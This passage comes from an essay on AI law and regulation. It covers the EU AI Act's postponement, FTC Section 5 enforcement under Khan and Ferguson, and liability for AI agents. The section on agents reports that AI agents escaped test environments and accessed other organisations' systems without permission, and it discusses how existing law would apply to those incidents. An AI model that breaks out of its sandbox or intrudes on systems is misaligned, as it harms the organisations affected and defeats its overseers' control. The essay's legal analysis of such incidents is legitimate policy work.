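*CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), which Jasanoff wrote with Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, comes closest to AI Now's charge. In 1975, leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines for genetic engineering. They concentrated on accidental escapes from laboratories and left out ethics, ownership and the effects on farming. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut argue that for many American biologists self-regulation was "a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention", and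 that it worked, because Congress passed no national law. The neglected questions came up again years later in boycotts and trade disputes over genetically modified crops.

The history of genetic engineering also complicates AI Now's argument. The Reagan administration regulated the products of genetic engineering under existing laws, which Jasanoff and her co-authors see as a settlement that suited the scientists. In that case, the people who wanted light regulation said that existing law was enough. Kak and Myers West say that the AI industry gains when people say it is not. Either claim can therefore serve an industry, depending on what existing law requires and whether anyone enforces it.

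### When companies ask for law, or for a slowdown

A company's motive for making a claim is a reason to check the claim against evidence the company does not control, but it does not make the claim false. The copyright suits against AI companies, for example, have moved slowly, regardless of who benefits from saying so.

Companies sometimes want law sooner. The law professor Ryan Calo told Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, that Google asked Nevada for a law allowing driverless cars. Legislators acted quickly, but they wrote the law around Google's car and defined the technology as any computer doing what a driver would do. Luxury carmakers then realised that lane correction and self-parking might require a special licence plate and a $10 million bond, and Nevada had to repeal the law within a year.

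Leaders of AI companies have also supported slowing down. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Their support for a slowdown counts against the simple theory that the industry cites speed only to resist restraint. But a slowdown could still benefit the companies that are already ahead, which is why such agreements raise concerns under competition law.

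AI Now's theory can explain this evidence too easily. Kak and Myers West wrote in 2023 that "both the excitement and anxiety" about large models reinforced the industry's account of their importance, citing an open letter calling for a pause as an example of the anxiety. If enthusiasm and calls to stop both help the industry, nothing a company says can count against the theory, so what legislators do under pressure is better evidence.

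### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act comes close to placing the burden of proof where AI Now wants it, on companies. They must show that "high-risk" systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

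The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific steps a company can follow. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

More than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and the AI company Mistral, had already called for a two-year pause in an open letter in July 2025. A Commission spokesman promptly said there would be none, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. This does not prove that the letter changed the Commission's mind, since Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause and the standards would have been late without any lobbying.

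The late standards were a real obstacle. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and risk a fine if a regulator disagrees. But legislators chose to postpone the Act's duties. The Act never made those duties conditional on the standards, and it allowed the Commission to write common specifications if the standards bodies failed to deliver. Legislators could also have kept the date and asked regulators to be lenient with companies that made an honest attempt to comply.

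The EU made that choice quickly. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. Changing a date is much easier than writing a new legal code, but the amendment shows that legislators can meet a deadline when they agree on what to do.

The postponement also exposes a weakness in AI Now's remedy. Under a strict burden of proof, companies could not have sold high-risk products until the standards were ready. Instead, legislators let companies keep selling them without the new duties. A job applicant rejected by hiring software must rely on older data protection and discrimination law until December 2027, when the Act's main protections begin to apply.

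## "No AI exemption": existing US law applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

American regulators also have to rely on older law, because Congress has passed no general statute on AI. On 25 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, four federal agencies promised to enforce the laws they already had: the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, said in its announcement that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

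The agencies were denying the coverage claim, not making a new rule. Whether they were right depends on what the existing statutes cover. For the FTC, the main statute is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair methods of competition.

### What Section 5 forbids

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. Leaving out a fact can be as deceptive as stating a false one. A company also needs a reasonable basis for the claims it makes about its product.

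Unfairness has a separate three-part test. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to them or to competition must not outweigh it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, explains in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

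Neither test depends on which technology a company used or whether it meant harm. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the Act in 1994, long before pharmacies could use facial recognition. In December 2023, the FTC applied it to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters. According to EPIC, the FTC found substantial injury, especially to women and to Black, Asian and Latino shoppers, and faulted Rite Aid for failing to test or monitor the accuracy of its matches.

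A company can be fully covered by Section 5 of the FTC Act and still have little to fear from a first violation, because the FTC's remedies are limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped the agency from going straight to federal court to recover consumers' money, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It usually seeks an order about future conduct and can ask for fines if the company breaks that order.

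### Khan's lesson from IBM and AT&T

Eight days after the joint statement, Khan published an essay in *The New York Times* on how the government should regulate AI. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) summarises the essay. Khan warned that a few companies controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that smaller AI firms needed. She also expected AI to help fraudsters and to make it easier for companies to collude on prices or charge different customers different amounts.

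Khan compared this moment with the early 2000s, when the government left online services largely alone and a few of them came to dominate the internet. She preferred the older example of IBM, which began selling its software separately from its machines after the government brought an antitrust suit against it in 1969. Khan credited that change with creating "trillions of dollars of growth". In 1982, AT&T settled another antitrust suit by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies.

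These cases were slow. The IBM case lasted 13 years, and AT&T settled eight years after the government sued. But IBM announced the change to its software sales in 1969, within months of the suit, so a company may respond to a case long before a judge decides it. IBM also had commercial reasons for the change, and historians disagree about how much the suit mattered. Khan granted that AI was "moving swiftly" but argued that officials could already see the risks and had statutes that addressed them.

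### Rytr: one statute, two readings

The FTC's case against Rytr shows that how those statutes apply to AI depends heavily on who interprets them. Rytr sold AI writing tools, including one that produced customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against the company as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of cases.

According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool often produced reviews with details unrelated to what the user had typed in. Subscribers could generate as many reviews as they liked. The FTC majority under Khan argued that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a doctrine that can make a supplier liable for equipping others to deceive. It also argued that the service was unfair because its likely only use was to post fake reviews and it had almost no legitimate value to offset the harm.

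Rytr settled, so no court tested either theory. The final order, issued in December 2024, barred the company for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners, had dissented. He argued that the tool had both lawful and unlawful uses, that it was not deceptive in itself, and that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive use. He also warned that such cases could discourage AI development and might violate the First Amendment by restricting tools that people use to speak.

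Ferguson and the majority disagreed about how to describe Rytr's product. If Rytr sold a general writing aid, Ferguson's view is hard to reject, since nobody would hold the maker of a word processor liable for a forged letter. The majority had in mind a narrower product, a review generator that invented details about purchases. A satisfied customer might want help writing a review, but has no honest use for invented details. Even so, the customer could delete them before posting, and the FTC's case would have been much stronger with evidence of fake reviews that had misled shoppers.

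President Trump made Ferguson chair in January 2025. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, change or drop those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency relied on both the plan and the weakness of the original complaint. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains the agency's reasoning that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself or had reason to know its users would. The new majority concluded that Rytr had not violated Section 5, so the order did not benefit consumers.

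This result came from a change in who held the FTC's majority and how much they wanted to enforce the statute against AI tools, not from the speed of technology. The FTC had taken about three months to get from complaint to final order, and it reversed itself a year later on the same allegations about the same product. Ferguson had set out his reading of Section 5 before the 2024 election, so he did not invent it to suit the Action Plan. Speed did play a part in the plan's rhetoric, which described AI as a "race for global AI dominance" and used that race as a reason to regulate less.

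The FTC has kept bringing cases against companies that lie about AI. DiResta describes a service called "Active Listening", whose sellers said it used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's smart devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. One seller agreed to pay $880,000 and two others $25,000 each. The FTC also obtained an order against Workado, which had advertised that its AI-text detector was trained on a broad range of writing, although the underlying model was built mainly for academic work. Khan's FTC would probably have brought both cases. Under Ferguson there is still no AI exemption for false advertising, but a company that sells a tool other people might misuse faces a much lower risk of FTC action.

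### Section 5 against state AI laws

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. According to DiResta's summary, the theory is that AI companies have marketed their systems as designed to give the best answer they can, so consumers reasonably expect answers that are meant to be true. A company may therefore deceive consumers if it secretly steers the answers towards some other goal. An unintended error by the system is not deceptive in itself, and a company can protect itself by clearly telling users about the other goal outside the fine print.

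So far this is ordinary deception law. But EPIC objects that the FTC's proposal suggests companies may violate Section 5 by complying with state AI laws, many of which aim to prevent discrimination. On this theory, a developer that adjusts a hiring model to satisfy such a law would not be giving users the accurate output they expect.

EPIC replies that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state law, so a company that obeys it misleads nobody. It adds that discrimination by an algorithm is itself likely to be unfair under Section 5. If someone loses an apartment because of a biased screening tool, the injury is substantial, the person had no say in which tool the landlord used, and the bias has no benefit large enough to justify the harm. On that reading, the FTC would be threatening companies for preventing discrimination that Section 5 already forbids.

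The first reply is less convincing than the second, because people may expect a company to comply with state law without knowing that compliance changes the answers they get. But the FTC's disclosure rule seems to solve that problem, since a developer could comply with the state law and tell its users so. The conflict would then be smaller than EPIC fears, though the prospect of an FTC investigation might still make a cautious company hesitate.

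EPIC's strongest objection is that the FTC cannot override state law with a policy statement. Congress can override state law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Policy statements also do not bind courts. The FTC's statement was still a proposal when DiResta described it on 19 August 2026. Under Ferguson, the FTC would use Section 5 in an unfamiliar way, to discourage compliance with AI statutes that states have already passed. Khan had invoked it so that regulators would not have to wait for AI statutes.

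### Who answers for an AI agent?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Ferguson's response was much like Khan's. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September that existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried before anyone wrote new law. He also complained that companies talk about agents as if they were people to escape blame. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

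That comparison fits an agent that follows instructions better than it fits these incidents, since nobody at the companies had told the agents to break into anything. A better comparison might be a contractor whose machine rolls off the building site, where liability depends on whether the contractor took proper care. Ferguson's position is also easier to reconcile with his Rytr dissent than it first appears. In Rytr, he objected to punishing a developer for what customers might do. Here the companies were running the agents themselves, and the intrusions had already happened.

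On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, add that the inquiry also covers METR, the non-profit evaluator. They report that the FTC had started the inquiry before the OpenAI incident, so it was not a response to it. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates its opening to the summer. An investigation under existing law can begin quickly, but it only gathers evidence, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation.

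Deception may be the easier violation to prove. In late September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can enforce such promises, since a company that publicly promises safeguards and doesn't provide them may be misleading its customers. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers and the direct victims of these incidents were organisations.

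### The problem of intent

Criminal law is harder to apply to AI. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. By early August, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) had asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder was an autonomous agent.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of that summer's events would make them read like a criminal indictment. But an employee has intentions that a prosecutor can prove, and Congress wrote the Act with human offenders in mind. OpenAI's human staff did not intend the break-in.

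Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found former officials and lawyers divided. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not look to the Act "as the statute exists today". Under the department's guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known what its agents might do, but that no company can say so after three or four incidents.

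Kajunju is right about what companies know, but that knowledge probably doesn't amount to intent. Running an agent despite knowing that it might break into a computer is closer to what lawyers call recklessness. The Act punishes reckless damage, but only when the access was intentional. In Bennett Moses's terms, the Act looks under-inclusive.

Repeated incidents matter more in civil cases. In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and each new incident makes the next one more foreseeable. Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both hold AI companies to account. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he calls the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for the task. But state courts often refuse negligence damages for purely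 financial loss, which may be all that a hacked company suffers.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Ohm expects a period of "confusing case law" while judges work out how old statutes apply, and would prefer Congress to settle the matter.

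He asked for two main changes. Congress could let people sue developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack. It could also adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. According to Liu, Ohm had in mind physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would remove the problem of proving intent, because the victim would not have to show anyone's state of mind.

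Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have also announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as a recklessness test that would apply to careless design by developers and careless deployment by users. That standard is lower than intent but higher than Ohm's strict liability.

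### The EU's research exemption

In Article 2(8) of the AI Act, EU legislators deliberately excluded research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company puts them on the market. European lawyers are arguing about this exclusion, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some think it puts the testing behind the agent incidents outside the Act.

Under the same provision, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If an agent reached another organisation's computers during a test, the developer could argue that it had planned a closed test which went wrong, even though the agent certainly affected the real world. The exclusion applies only before release, so it is less helpful to a company testing a model already on sale. Legislators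 wanted to leave researchers alone, apparently because they assumed that a system still in testing could do little harm to outsiders. If that assumption no longer holds, the exclusion has lost part of its justification.

### The same premise, opposite policies

Dickinson writes in a January 2026 article that "Fraud is still fraud", and Khan could have agreed. But Dickinson uses the line to argue against new AI statutes and wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general", while AI Now wants both enforcement and new law.

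Part of the disagreement is about who gains from new statutes. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any rules that Congress writes, because each company has far more at stake than any one member of the public. Dickinson's examples include a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. AI Now also fears the power of large companies, but sees weak regulation as one of its sources.

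Dickinson also worries that officials will enforce technology-specific rules selectively. Enforcement of Section 5 since 2023 suggests that general rules carry the same risk. The statute's wording did not change between Khan and Ferguson, yet a 20-year ban lasted one year. Dickinson would trust judges more than agencies. Judges do not change with each election as agency leaders do, but they can decide only the cases that someone brings.

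Both sides can use the hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to support their case. Dickinson uses it as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking, and could say that Ohm has found a hole in the kind of law that Congress should avoid, while negligence law still applies. Ohm agrees about negligence but wants strict liability as well. Common-law judges developed strict liability in the nineteenth century for unusually dangerous activities and have since applied it to blasting with explosives. They could extend it to AI agents without Congress. Ohm told the senators that the country could not wait years for a complete system of AI law, and the copyright suits suggest that waiting for judges could take just as long.
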